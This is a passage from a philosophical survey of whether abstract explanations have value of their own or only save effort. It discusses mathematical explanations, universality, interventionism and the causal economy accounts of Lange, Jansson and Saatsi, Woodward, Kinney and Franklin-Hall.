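One explanation can be more abstract than another in some of these ways but not in others. In *How to define levels of explanation and evaluate their indispensability*, Clarke (2017) imagines two epidemiologists who want to explain why at least a million people in a country carried herpes in 1990. One traces the chain of infections that led to each carrier. The other cites the number of carriers in 1989, the scarcity of condoms, and the structure of the network of sexual relationships. The second explanation is easier to take in, and it uses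 a weaker fact about 1989, that at least 900,000 people carried the virus, without naming them. But its generalization covers no more cases than the first one's, because it is about whole populations and the first one's is about individual people. Clarke adds that "lower-level" has at least four definitions, and that the argument from abstractness is much more promising on some of them than on others.

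In the pigeon's case, the two generalizations cover the same bird and the same colours, but "red" cites a weaker fact than the list of shades and is easier to take in. Clarke favours citing weaker facts because of what he calls laconic explanations, which give a fact and leave the listener to work out the generalization. If we say only that Eve took over 1,000 milligrams, a listener can infer that any dose above that level would have made her hallucinate and that any lower dose would not. If we say that she took exactly 2,500 milligrams, the listener learns much less. But the list of shades leaves nothing to infer, so Clarke's reason doesn't favour "red" over it. The remaining reasons for preferring the weaker fact are Strevens's idea of difference-making and the idea that an explanation is better if it fits more cases.

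Clarke finds this last idea ambiguous, in Weslake's version as well as in others. It may mean that we can reuse an explanation, as when an explanation of Eve's hallucinations also works for a monkey called Mojo. Clarke calls this an extrinsic virtue, and hardly anyone would deny it. Or it may mean that we understand *Eve's* hallucinations better because the explanation also fits Mojo, which would be an intrinsic virtue. The independent-value view depends on the intrinsic claim. "The target was red" will certainly be useful again when the target is crimson. But to conclude that it also helps us better understand why the pigeon pecked at the scarlet target, we need a further principle, such as the unificationist one that understanding consists in fitting cases into broad patterns.

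## Do some explanations work by showing what the outcome does not depend on?

Most of the explanations discussed so far cite causes, and the dispute has been about how coarsely to describe them. Some philosophers think abstraction is most clearly valuable in explanations that leave out the particular causes and rely on mathematics or on very general features of a system. In these cases the outcome seems to follow regardless of the details, and one might conclude that this independence explains it. If so, some abstract explanations don't work by answering questions about how the outcome would have changed.

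### Strawberries and pendulums

*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange 2013) describes a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. Describing how she moved her hands and which child got which strawberry would show only how this attempt failed, not why every attempt would fail. Similar explanations show why something is possible, such as arranging 81 stamps in a 9 by 9 array, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*.

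Lange calls such explanations distinctively mathematical. On his account, they show that the outcome had to happen, with a stronger necessity than any causal law could give it. Even if the laws of physics had been different, 23 things would not have divided into three equal groups. The explanation includes some facts that could have been otherwise, such as the number of children, but anyone asking the question already assumes these. Whoever asks also assumes that strawberries don't multiply when handed out, so Lange denies that the explanation relies on this causal fact.

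He thinks an explanation can leave out detail and still be causal, as ordinary causal explanations do. He grants that the number of strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure, because she would have succeeded with 24. But he holds that the number explains her failure by making success mathematically impossible, not by being a cause.

Mathematics can also be part of a causal explanation. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years, and biologists have suggested that prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators that also have cycles. A 17-year cycle coincides with a 4-year cycle only once in 68 years, whereas a 16-year cycle would do so every 16 years. Lange regards the explanation of why cicadas evolved prime cycles as causal because it describes natural selection. Only the narrower fact that prime cycles coincide less often with predators' cycles has a distinctively mathematical explanation.

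His most detailed example is a double pendulum, in which one weight hangs from another. Let the upper weight *m* hang on a light rod of length *L*, and the lower weight *M* on a light rod of length *K*. If *α* and *β* are the angles of the rods from straight down, the potential energy is

*U* = −*mgL* cos *α* − *Mg*(*L* cos *α* + *K* cos *β*)

The pendulum is in equilibrium when *U* has zero slope in both angles, which requires sin *α* = sin *β* = 0. Each weight must therefore be directly below or above its pivot, so there are four equilibrium positions. Lange counts this as a causal explanation because *U* describes the forces acting on the pendulum.

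The other explanation uses only the fact that the pendulum has two angles. Each angle runs around a circle, so the possible positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. We can think of the potential energy as a height at each point of this surface. On a torus, the numbers of low points, saddle points and high points satisfy

low points − saddle points + high points = 0

There must be at least one low point and one high point, and therefore at least two saddle points, which makes at least four equilibria. We can make this argument without mentioning gravity or the masses, and Lange applies it equally to pendulums with uneven weights or with springs attached. But we have to assume that every saddle point is of the ordinary kind, because an unusual energy function could combine two saddles into one and leave only three equilibria. The result thus depends slightly more on the forces than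 Lange suggests.

A simple double pendulum and one with uneven weights and springs both have at least four equilibria. We could calculate the equilibria of each from its own forces, but Lange argues that this would make the similarity look like a coincidence. The argument about the torus gives one reason that applies to both, and he thinks only this argument explains why they are alike. This is a better case for non-causal explanation than the strawberries are, because we can learn nothing about one pendulum from the forces in the other.

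### The bridges of Königsberg

Eighteenth-century Königsberg was a town like the one in Blanchard's bridge example, with seven bridges joining four landmasses and no round tour that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler explained why such a tour was impossible. Every visit to a landmass uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so each landmass needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg, one landmass had five and the others had three each.

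Christopher Pincock, in *A Role for Mathematics in the Physical Sciences* (2007), calls this an abstract explanation because it appeals mainly to the formal relations among the parts of the system. It would still apply if the bridges turned to gold. He thinks it is better than an explanation from microphysics because it picks out the structure that makes the walk impossible. But he also says that a round tour would have been possible if every landmass had had an even number of bridges. So he describes both something the outcome does not depend on (the bridges' material) and something it does depend on (their arrangement).

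### Fluids, magnets and minimal models

In physics, independence from detail can be much more surprising. If we heat a liquid and its vapour in a sealed container, their densities become more alike until, at a critical temperature *T*ᶜ, they are the same. Just below that temperature, the difference between the densities is proportional to (*T*ᶜ − *T*)^*β*, where *β* is about 0.33. The critical temperature varies widely from one fluid to another, but *β* is the same for fluids with very different molecules. Some magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent as they approach their own critical temperature. Physicists call this shared behaviour universality.

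They explain it with a method called the renormalization group. In one version, a physicist

1. describes how neighbouring units of the system interact,
2. groups the units into blocks and represents each block by a single new unit,
3. shrinks the scale so that the blocks replace the original units, and works out how they interact, and
4. repeats the procedure many times.

Most of the differences between fluids shrink with each repetition. At their critical points, many different systems therefore approach the same description, called a fixed point. The procedure's behaviour near this fixed point determines *β*. Systems that approach the same fixed point belong to the same universality class. A system's class depends on a few features, such as its symmetries and its number of spatial dimensions. According to The Bactra Review's *A New Kind of Science*, there are far fewer universality classes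 than phase transitions, so a physicist can use a toy model with the right symmetries to make accurate predictions about iron near its transition.

A simpler calculation shows how details disappear. We start with many independent random numbers from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In each round, we add the numbers in pairs and divide each sum by √2, which keeps the variance at 1. Each round divides the distribution's skewness, a measure of its asymmetry, by √2 and halves its excess kurtosis, which compares its tails with those of a bell curve. After ten rounds, only 1/32 of the original skewness and 1/1,024 of the excess kurtosis remain. Coin tosses and die rolls, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, therefore end up with almost the same bell-shaped distribution.

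Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that highly simplified models can explain by showing what an outcome does not depend on. One of their examples is a model fluid whose particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Real fluids don't work like this, but the model reproduces how they flow through a pipe. In their view, the model is explanatory because of an account of why it and real fluids all behave alike on a large scale despite their differences. They reject the view that shared features, such as conserving momentum, make it explanatory, because a list of these features doesn't explain why they are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, or why such different fluids have them in common.

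*Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later defence of this approach, argues that scientists often explain a pattern with a minimal model from the same universality class as the real systems. It contrasts this with the search for common causes or mechanisms.

One could answer that a successful account of why the other details don't matter also identifies the features that do. The model would then explain the flow because it has those features, and the account would be our reason for trusting the model.

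### Three kinds of abstractness

Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, reply that these explanations work as causal ones do, by showing what the outcome depends on. They think the examples seem special because they are abstract in several ways at once. An explanation can still apply when we change the physical make-up of the system, the laws of nature, or the value of the explanatory variable. They compare these examples with a pendulum whose period *T* depends on its length *l* and on gravity *g* through the equation *T* ≈ 2π√(*l*/*g*).

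| What we change | Strawberries | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| The physical make-up | Marbles instead of strawberries | A cord of another material that doesn't stretch |
| The laws of nature | Different laws for solid matter | Gravity as a force or as curved spacetime |
| The value of the variable cited | 21, 22 or 24 strawberries | Other lengths, or weaker gravity on the Moon |

The explanation of the pendulum's period is an ordinary causal explanation, yet it is abstract in all three ways. Jansson and Saatsi would therefore find it surprising if the mathematical explanations got their explanatory power from a completely different source. They argue that the kind of abstractness in the last row is the relevant one, because we learn how the outcome could have been different only from changes to the cited variable. For example, the mother fails with 23 strawberries but would have succeeded with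 21 or 24.

To test this, they vary how much we know about the changes that would have let her succeed, and keep the rest of the explanation equally abstract. Suppose first that we know only that her failure was mathematically necessary, and have no idea what would have let her succeed. We probably couldn't then explain her failure. If we also learn that 24 strawberries would have worked, we have a thin explanation, and if we learn that any multiple of three would have worked, we have a much better one. The explanation is equally independent of the laws and of what strawberries are made of in each case, so Jansson and Saatsi conclude that this independence isn't what improves it.

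Lange can't easily object that the first stage seems poor because it leaves out *why* the mother had to fail. He says his explanation includes the fact that 3 does not divide 23, but no proof or explanation of that fact.

Jansson and Saatsi construct a similar test for Königsberg, using only towns with four connected landmasses and at most two bridges between any pair. There are 624 such arrangements if we tell the landmasses apart, and a round tour is possible in exactly the 78 where every landmass has an even number of bridges. Somebody could discover this by trying them all, without any graph theory, and then explain that Königsberg has no round tour because some landmass has an odd number of bridges. This explanation is as independent of building materials and physical laws as Euler's, but shallower. Jansson and Saatsi attribute the whole difference in depth to the wider range of towns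 that Euler's theorem covers.

Jansson and Saatsi's comparison is less clear-cut than they suggest, because Euler also showed that every visit uses two bridges. Somebody who extended the search to towns with ten landmasses could answer many more what-if questions, but would still not know why an odd number of bridges is an obstacle. If their explanation seems hardly any deeper than before, some of the depth of Euler's explanation must come from his reasoning and not from the range of his theorem. Jansson and Saatsi treat the reason the generalization is true as a separate question.

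### The direction of explanation

An account based on mathematical necessity also needs to specify which fact explains which, and Craver and Povich (2017) object in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that Lange's doesn't. Suppose the mother of three succeeds in sharing her strawberries equally without cutting any. It follows with the same mathematical necessity that she didn't have 23. But her success doesn't explain why she didn't have 23. The reason may be that the shop sold them in boxes of 24.

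Interventionists can often settle the direction of an explanation by asking what changes when we intervene. Jansson and Saatsi don't want to rely on causal interventions in every case, so they propose checking which fact fixes the other. The number of strawberries fixes whether the mother can succeed, but not vice versa, so the explanation runs from the number to the outcome.

This test works because many different numbers lead to the same result. It can't show whether the variable explains the outcome or the reverse when the two match one-to-one, as in the bridge example. If every landmass has an even number of bridges, we can infer that a tour is possible, and vice versa. To get a direction of explanation, Jansson and Saatsi have to go back to the detailed arrangement, which we change by building or removing bridges. The test becomes less useful for finding this direction as a coarse variable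 fits its outcome more closely.

### Counterfactual theories without interventions

Alexander Reutlinger has proposed a counterfactual theory that covers causal and non-causal explanations alike. In its basic form, it requires that

- the generalizations and particular facts in the explanation, and the statement of the outcome, are at least approximately true,
- the generalizations and facts together imply the outcome, or imply how probable it is, and
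- the generalizations support at least one claim of the form "if these facts had been different, the outcome or its probability would have been different".

The last condition resembles Woodward's minimal condition but doesn't mention interventions. An explanation is causal if the dependence it describes is causal, and non-causal otherwise. So Reutlinger can agree with Lange that some explanations are non-causal and still hold that they work by answering what-if questions.

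He also applies the theory to critical behaviour. The renormalization argument shows that *β* doesn't depend on most molecular details, but that some changes would put a system in a different universality class. Changing the number of dimensions, for example, changes *β* from 1/8 in the standard two-dimensional model of a magnet to about 0.33 in the three-dimensional one. Lange's pendulums fit the theory too. The positions of a single pendulum form a circle, so it must have at least two equilibria, while a triple pendulum has at least eight if we again exclude unusual saddles. The minimum therefore depends on the number of links, though it hardly depends on the forces.

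These examples suggest that good non-causal explanations support change-relating claims, which say how the outcome would have differed if something else had. But supporting such claims isn't enough for an explanation. If a pendulum's period had been longer, its length would have been greater, yet the period doesn't explain the length. Reutlinger's three conditions don't exclude this case by themselves, so the theory also needs an account of the direction of explanation.

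In *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism* (2020), Kareem Khalifa, Gabriel Doble and Jared Millson raise several objections to the proposal that all explanations have in common that they support change-relating claims. Even if every explanation did support such claims, this might be a by-product of whatever makes it explanatory. Lange's view of the strawberries is an example. He accepts that 24 would have divided evenly, but he thinks the explanation is that 23 cannot. The strawberry test is meant to answer this worry, because it shows that the explanation improves as we add change-relating claims and keep the necessity fixed.

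### Is "it would have been the same" a what-if answer?

If the strawberries had been marbles, the mother would still have failed. This seems to answer a what-if question, because it tells us what would have happened if something had been different. If it does, perhaps the derivative view can accept that independence explains, because facts about independence are just more what-if answers.

Jansson and Saatsi agree that saying what an outcome doesn't depend on answers a what-if question in a broad sense, but they count an answer as explanatory only if it says how the outcome would change if something else changed. They allow that learning what doesn't matter can be useful, because it can correct a mistake about what the outcome depends on. Someone who thinks that the walk through Königsberg fails because people start in the wrong place will benefit from hearing that the starting place makes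 no difference. But nobody thinks that the walk fails because the bridges are made of stone, and hearing that it would also fail with wooden bridges doesn't seem to explain anything.

A strict rule of this kind would also exclude answers that defenders of the derivative view need. An explanation of the pigeon's pecking could compare scarlet with every non-red colour without mentioning the other shades of red. It would give all the change-relating answers that "red" gives, since both imply that any non-red colour would have prevented the pecking. It would leave out only that the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson and the other reds. If answers like that don't count, the incomplete explanation is as good as "red".

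It would be worse to count every fact about what an outcome does not depend on as explanatory. In Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant, and the pills would then help to explain why. We could also improve any explanation by adding that the outcome would have been the same if the Moon had been green. The derivative view would no longer distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

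A moderate rule avoids both problems. It requires at least one change-relating answer, as Woodward's minimal condition does, and counts a same-outcome answer only if some other change to the same factor would alter the outcome. The answer about crimson counts because making the target green would have stopped the pecking, while the answers about the pills and the Moon don't. Woodward's definition of conditional irrelevance is similarly restricted to details that can make a difference when we don't hold the coarse variables fixed.

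The restriction also leaves a real disagreement with Lange. It allows the fact that the mother would have failed with 22 strawberries, because the number of strawberries matters. It excludes the fact that she would have failed under different laws of physics, because no change in those laws would have let her divide 23 equally. Lange thinks this extra necessity is what explains her failure.

The moderate rule doesn't help show that abstraction has value of its own. The full list of shades also implies that the pigeon would have pecked at crimson, so "red" and the list are still equally good explanations under that rule.

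### Explaining why the details do not matter

One can know that a detail makes no difference without knowing why. Woodward (2023) discusses this in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, which comments on Batterman's book *A Middle Way*. Batterman asks how systems that differ on a small scale can show the same pattern on a larger one. Woodward wonders whether conditional irrelevance captures at least part of what the renormalization group shows. But he notes that his definition of conditional irrelevance gives no method for finding the variables that matter, while the renormalization group provides one for certain problems.

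He agrees with Batterman that this kind of independence needs an explanation, but doubts that every case does. Under Newton's theory of gravity, red and blue masses behave alike, but there was no underlying theory on which colour might matter, so there is nothing puzzling to explain. By contrast, physicists have good reason to regard fluids and magnets as very different, so their shared behaviour is surprising.

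Woodward also gives an example from neuroscience. Experimenters rewired the brains of ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The ferrets performed some visual tasks as well as normal ferrets but did worse on others. Besides reporting that the rewiring made no difference to certain tasks, we can explain why by adding that the rewired auditory cortex develops columns of cells similar to those in normal visual cortex and carries out similar computations.

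Deriving the outcome from the underlying physics might not explain this sort of independence either. Barry Loewer and David Albert hold that the generalizations of all the sciences follow in principle from the fundamental laws, a very orderly early universe and a probability distribution over its possible detailed states. Woodward replies that such a derivation would not by itself show how much the generalizations depend on the exact starting conditions. They might hold for almost any similar beginning or only for a very special one.

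Defenders of the derivative view can accommodate much of this by treating the independence itself as an outcome and asking what it depends on. In the calculation with random numbers, the final distribution hardly depends on the original one. This would change if the numbers were copies of one another, because adding them would then leave the shape of the distribution unchanged. It would also change if the variance were infinite, because the sums would not approach the usual bell curve. Similarly, molecular details matter to a fluid's density when it is far from its critical point. These are all change-relating answers about when the details matter. A list of only what *β* would be for various molecules omits them, and the renormalization argument helps to supply them.

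Some of these questions go beyond interventions in Woodward's sense. He distinguishes changes a single system can undergo, such as gas molecules moving to new positions, from comparisons between different systems, such as a gas and a magnet. No physical process turns a gas into a magnet, and the transformations that relate them are mathematical. Pincock makes a related objection to applying interventionism to highly abstract explanations, which may not be about any particular object. Jansson and Saatsi reply that even ordinary explanations are usually about a kind of system. An explanation of a pendulum's period, for example, shows how period varies with length for pendulums in general. Similarly, we could ask how *β* varies with dimension and symmetry in systems near a critical point. Answering that requires more than interventions on one object. It requires the broader idea of dependence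 that Jansson, Saatsi and Reutlinger accept.

Suppose somebody also had a complete list of these answers. They would know the value of *β* for every possible system and the conditions under which molecular details matter. They would have every what-if answer that a physicist can get from the renormalization argument. They could also see that the match between fluids and magnets is no coincidence, if that means only that their exponents stay equal through a wide range of changes and depend on the same few features.

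But they would not have the steps of the argument, in which repeated grouping makes the differences shrink. They would be like someone who has tried every arrangement of bridges without noticing that each visit uses two bridges. A defender of the independent-value view can say that the steps provide understanding that the answers don't. To reject this, a defender of the derivative view has to hold that the steps are valuable only for finding and checking the answers.

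## Is the advantage of abstraction only that it saves effort?

On the economy view, abstract variables are valuable only because they save effort. They are like the steps of the renormalization group, which might be of no use to someone who already had every answer the method provides. A defender of this view has to explain why people prefer "red" to the full list of shades, and why they sometimes choose a coarse variable that gives a few wrong answers.

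### Paying for distinctions

Suppose a dial with ten positions controls a light bulb. The bulb is on in positions 7 to 10 and off in positions 1 to 6, though it would also be on in position 6 if not for a bad contact. The dial is at 8, and we want to explain why the bulb is on. We can use a ten-value variable for the dial's exact position, with a rule that covers all ten, or a two-value variable for whether the dial is in its upper half. For each position, we can ask whether the bulb would have been on if the dial had been there. We can answer all ten questions correctly with the ten-value variable, but we get position 6 wrong with the two-value variable.

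We can score an explanation by the share of questions it answers correctly, minus a penalty *c* for each value that its variable distinguishes. The ten-value variable scores 1 − 10*c*, and the two-value variable scores 0.9 − 2*c*. If *c* is 0.02, the two-value variable scores higher, at 0.86 against 0.80. The scores are equal when *c* is 0.0125, and the ten-value variable scores higher when *c* is smaller than that. If we repair the contact, the two-value variable answers every question correctly and scores 1 − 2*c*. Its score is then 8*c* higher than the ten-value variable's, which is an advantage for any positive *c*.

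| Cost per value | Ten positions | Two halves, bad contact | Two halves, contact repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.0125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.975 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, point out that a working ten-position dial and a simple on–off switch satisfy Woodward's later version of proportionality equally well, because each gives complete control over the bulb. When two variables tie like this, saving even a little effort is a reason to prefer the simpler one. "Red" and the list of shades also tie on what-if answers, so a defender of the economy view can explain the preference for "red" without giving abstraction any further value.

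We still need to know what determines the effort required. The example also treats all ten questions as equally important, which would be a mistake for somebody who often leaves the dial at 6.

### What the detail is worth to somebody

Kinney (2018), in *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations*, proposes a measure of depth that depends on who wants the explanation and what they have to decide. We ask how much this person would pay to learn which value an intervention had given the cause before choosing what to do. If they choose action *a* and the outcome is *e*, let their payoff in money be *u*(*a*,*e*). For somebody who simply maximizes expected money, learning the value of the cause *C* is then worth

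*V*(*C*) = Σ *p*(*c*) maxₐ Σ *p*(*e*|*c*) *u*(*a*,*e*) − maxₐ Σ *p*(*e*) *u*(*a*,*e*)

Here *p*(*e*|*c*) is the probability of *e* when an intervention sets *C* to *c*. The first term is the expected payoff of someone who learns *C* before choosing, and the second is that of someone who doesn't. Free information never lowers the expected payoff, so a detailed variable is worth at least as much as a coarse one. But it may be worth no more, even if the detail affects the outcome.

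In *Getting the details just right* (2018), Kinney imagines an insurance agent, Smith, who must decide whether to sell life insurance to Jones. Suppose that 60% of applicants don't smoke, 20% smoke lightly and 20% smoke heavily, and that their chances of lung cancer are 1%, 4% and 20%. A policy earns $1,000 if the customer stays healthy and loses money if the customer develops cancer. The table shows what information about an applicant is worth to Smith for two sizes of that loss.

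| Loss if the customer develops cancer | Whom Smith should insure | Value of learning whether they smoke | Value of learning how much they smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | Non-smokers and light smokers | $80 | $200 |
| $49,000 | Non-smokers only | $300 | $300 |

The medical facts are the same in both rows. With the smaller loss, Smith should pay up to $120 extra to find out how much an applicant smokes. With the larger loss, she should pay nothing extra, because she would turn down every smoker anyway.

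Kinney holds that an explanation has the right amount of detail for somebody when it includes all the information they would pay for and none they consider worthless. On this view, if Jones develops lung cancer and Smith's loss is $9,000, she should prefer the explanation that Jones smoked a certain number of cigarettes, but if her loss is $49,000, she should prefer the explanation that he is a smoker.

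Kinney accepts that the terms of an insurance policy affect how well smoking explains a cancer, though this may seem odd. He doubts that Franklin-Hall's Holy Grail, a standard independent of anyone's interests, is worth looking for. He argues that nature determines which theories are true, but that how much detail we use to state the truth depends partly on what we care about. When a reader objected that deciding whom to insure is different from seeking knowledge, Kinney replied that he only wanted to explain why people *sometimes* prefer coarse explanations. This claim is more modest than the economy view, which holds that abstraction is valuable only because it saves effort.

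Kinney and Lombrozo make a similar point about someone who wants to avoid lung cancer. Suppose one brand of cigarettes is slightly more dangerous than the others. This person would avoid all cigarettes anyway, so they have good reason to ignore the brand, even though it affects the risk. Kinney and Lombrozo call this lossy compression and object that Woodward's proportionality counts against it.

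In his reply, Woodward says that his main examples, such as the gas, involve almost no loss. He agrees that people often trade accuracy for other things, but he doubts there is one correct rate for this trade, and he asks how a theory should proceed if everyone uses a different one. Kinney and Lombrozo have since run experiments on how people make this trade.

In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* (2015), Angela Potochnik argues that the facts about what caused an event don't by themselves settle how to explain it. Many causal patterns contribute to the same event, and an adequate explanation describes the one that a research programme is investigating, so the choice depends on a field's interests rather than one person's decision.

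Suppose we ask why a species produces about as many sons as daughters. A geneticist might explain how the sex chromosomes separate when sperm form. An evolutionary biologist might answer that members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average, so natural selection favours parents who produce more of that sex. She may know all about chromosomes and leave them out because they aren't part of the pattern she is studying, even if they would be easy to include. But this shows only that she and the geneticist are answering different questions, not that a more abstract answer to the same question would be better.

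People also use explanations to communicate. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) base a formal account of causal explanation on a theory of conversation. They keep the interventionist idea that explanations answer what-if questions, and argue that several widely recognized explanatory virtues emerge naturally from this account. If they are right, some of the features we admire in explanations may be features of helpful communication.

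### Franklin-Hall's causal economy

Franklin-Hall also compares costs with benefits, but she tries to define both without referring to anyone's interests. Her main example is the Hermann grid, a pattern of black squares separated by white lines. Most people see grey smudges where the lines cross. On the classic explanation, which some researchers dispute, light falling on one point of the retina excites a nerve cell there, and light nearby inhibits it. At a crossing, the inhibition comes from four sides instead of two, so the cell fires less and the spot looks grey.

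This explanation treats the cells as black boxes and leaves out their chemistry, so it ranks lower by the what-if standard than a longer explanation that includes it. According to Franklin-Hall, Strevens also requires a complete explanation to include the mechanisms. She wants a theory under which the scientists' explanation can already be complete.

In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, she proposes that the best explanation cites the set of causal factors with the highest ratio of delivery to cost. A set of factors costs more if it rules out more ways the world might have been. It delivers more if it makes the outcome more stable, which we measure as follows:

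1. Consider many possible worlds that differ from ours by small physical changes before the outcome, and count those in which the outcome still happens.
2. Insert the cited factors into every world that lacks them, by what philosophers call a small miracle, and count again.
3. Subtract the first number from the second.

For the pigeon, suppose there are 1,000 such worlds. Ten shades of target are equally common, four of them red, and for each shade the lamp has failed in 5% of the worlds. The pigeon pecks in the 380 worlds where the target is red and the lamp works. If we make the target red in every world, it pecks in 950, an increase of 570. Making the target scarlet gives the same increase but rules out more possibilities, because it excludes the other reds. "Red" therefore has the better ratio of increase to possibilities ruled out.

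If we insert only a working lamp, the pigeon pecks in 400 worlds, so the lamp alone delivers only 20. Citing the lamp as well as the red target raises delivery from 570 to 620, or by about 9%, so adding the lamp improves the ratio of delivery to cost only if it raises the cost by less than that. Franklin-Hall concludes that explanations can usually leave out very stable conditions, such as the oxygen in a forest fire. In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, she uses this trade-off to explain why we call some necessary factors causes and treat others as background. Most philosophers had thought that only a pragmatic answer was possible.

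Franklin-Hall's account faces the problem she raised for Woodward. "A red target, or food, or tickling, or brain stimulation" rules out less than "a red target" does and may deliver about as much, so it could have the better ratio of what it delivers to what it rules out. She acknowledges that every account that favours abstraction faces this problem, but leaves it for another occasion.

She could perhaps exclude the combined explanation by allowing only the three ways she lists of making a description more abstract: replacing an exact value with a range, combining quantities such as mass and velocity into one, or describing a population instead of its members. Adding tickling does not seem to be any of these. But then the restriction, rather than economy, would exclude the combined explanation.

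If the share of correct answers stands in for delivery in the dial example, the coarse variable provides 0.45 of the answers per value and the detailed variable provides 0.1. Changing the cost of every value by the same proportion doesn't affect this order. Surprisingly, the ratio therefore favours the coarse variable even when getting the tenth answer right would add very little cost. Franklin-Hall doesn't settle exactly how to weigh delivery against cost, and she allows that the weights may depend partly on our abilities and interests.

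But she denies that abstraction is good only because our minds are limited. She says it also helps us find the most important causes, those that made the outcome more or less bound to happen. For example, a ball placed anywhere inside the rim of a bowl will end up at the bottom, so we learn a lot from knowing that it started inside the rim and hardly anything more from knowing its exact position. She calls such cases "sweet spots" and regards them as features of the world.

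A defender of the economy view can agree that sweet spots exist and ask why someone for whom detail takes no effort should stop at one. Franklin-Hall admits that a satisfying answer is hard to give, but thinks every theory of explanation has this difficulty. We can judge rules of inference by whether they lead to true beliefs, but we have no similar test for rules of explanation, because our only idea of full understanding comes from our idea of a good explanation. She therefore relies on scientific practice. But since scientists have limited time and memory, the economy view predicts much of the same practice.

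### Explanations that nobody has produced

We can compare a detailed explanation with a coarse one only if we have both, and often we have only the coarse one. Woodward therefore distinguishes claiming that an explanation exists in principle from actually giving one, for example by writing down equations and solving them to show what the outcome depends on. A researcher who had shown only that the laws of physics imply how the stock market behaves would still want to know which factors move share prices and how.

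His other example is superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said he did not understand why it happened. He had helped create quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons and light interact, and he knew it described the underlying physics. So an explanation already existed in principle. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later worked one out and won a Nobel Prize for it.

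What we can exhibit depends on our limitations, so this may seem to be the economy view in another form. Woodward replies that the distinction between an explanation existing and our having exhibited it is objective. A theorem may have a proof that nobody has found, and whether a mathematician has produced a proof is a matter of fact, even if mathematicians tend to produce proofs they can follow. People don't even have to be able to follow an explanation for it to be exhibited, since somebody could write out a derivation too long for any human to understand. Our limits therefore influence which explanations we have, but whether we have one doesn't depend on anyone's interests or opinions.

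The need to save effort also can't guarantee that a coarse explanation will succeed. It can explain why we look for coarse variables, but a full account must also include what has to be true of the world for them to work. Woodward's answer is conditional irrelevance, or something close to it.

He allows that scientists sometimes omit a tiny influence because it isn't worth the extra complexity. More often, he thinks, they leave factors out because they have no way to show how the outcome depends on them. Weighing detail against effort doesn't fit the second case well, because no detailed explanation is available, however much effort they spend. It does fit the pigeon example, since anyone can list the shades. The distinction therefore explains why economists don't use particle physics, but not why "red" would be better than the list.

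### A reasoner without limits

A reasoner who knew every detailed fact and law and could calculate anything instantly might stop citing redness, temperature and fox populations, and explain everything in full detail. She would still know that the pigeon would have pecked at crimson, because her list includes it. On the economy view, she would lose nothing. In the dial example, her case matches the last row of the first table, where the detailed variable does at least as well as either coarse one.

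Weslake would say that someone who gives detailed explanations usually loses one kind of depth, however fast she calculates, because her explanations apply to fewer possible situations than coarse ones do. She would avoid this loss only when her detailed explanation applied to exactly the same situations as the coarse one.

On Strevens's account, the reasoner's explanation of the pecking contains a mistake about relevance, however fast she can calculate, because the exact shade made no difference to whether the pigeon pecked. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* says that Strevens and Weslake both consider such detail inappropriate as well as unnecessary. But if Franklin-Hall is right that Strevens requires complete explanations to include mechanisms, Strevens would also want the reasoner to describe how the signal travels from the eye to the beak, using coarse variables at each step and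 including every step that made a difference.

Woodward would reject the demand to rank the two explanations, since he claims only that the coarse one is no worse when conditional irrelevance holds. The reasoner would see from her own calculations which molecular details are irrelevant to a gas's pressure. If she overlooked this, she would have missed a fact about gases, but she can know it and still give the detailed explanation.

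He also thinks such comparisons would count against too many standards. Scientists usually prefer theories that predict better or have fewer adjustable parameters. A complete physics might do best on these standards too, if we ignore that nobody can apply it to the stock market. But few people would conclude from this that economists should stop using these standards to compare their own theories.

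Neither Weslake nor Strevens can name a what-if question that the reasoner is unable to answer. To show that she has lost something, Weslake needs a further principle about generality, and Strevens needs one about relevance. The example doesn't independently support either principle. It doesn't establish the economy view either, because anyone who accepts one of the principles will deny that her explanations are as good as they could be.

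Even if Smith could calculate perfectly, she would still have to pay for Jones's medical records. In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward uses "resource constraints" to cover limits on acquiring information, storing it, using it to guide action and communicating it to others. He separates these constraints from aims such as finding a generalization that applies in many situations. "Smoking causes lung cancer" applies more widely than a precise claim about smoking twenty Marlboros a day for ten years. But a reasoner who already knew all the details of every new case would not need to carry over a generalization from old ones. So at least part of the value of wide application depends on our ignorance, even if it doesn't depend on how much effort we can make.

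Knowles and Saatsi (2019) take a similar view of mathematics in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*. They are responding to philosophers who infer that numbers exist from the fact that the best scientific explanations refer to them. These philosophers say, for instance, that explaining the 17-year cycle of cicadas by prime numbers is more general than any explanation that avoids numbers. Knowles and Saatsi reply that mathematics contributes to this generality only through what they call cognitive salience, meaning that it makes facts about physical dependence easier for "creatures like us" to grasp and use.

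If Knowles and Saatsi are right, a reasoner without limits could leave number theory out of her explanation and still know how the overlap between cicadas and predators depends on the lengths of their cycles. But they make this claim only about generality. Someone who thinks Euler's reasoning about the bridges provides more understanding than a list of which tours are possible could accept their account of generality and still disagree with the economy view.

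## Which level of explanation do people prefer in experiments?

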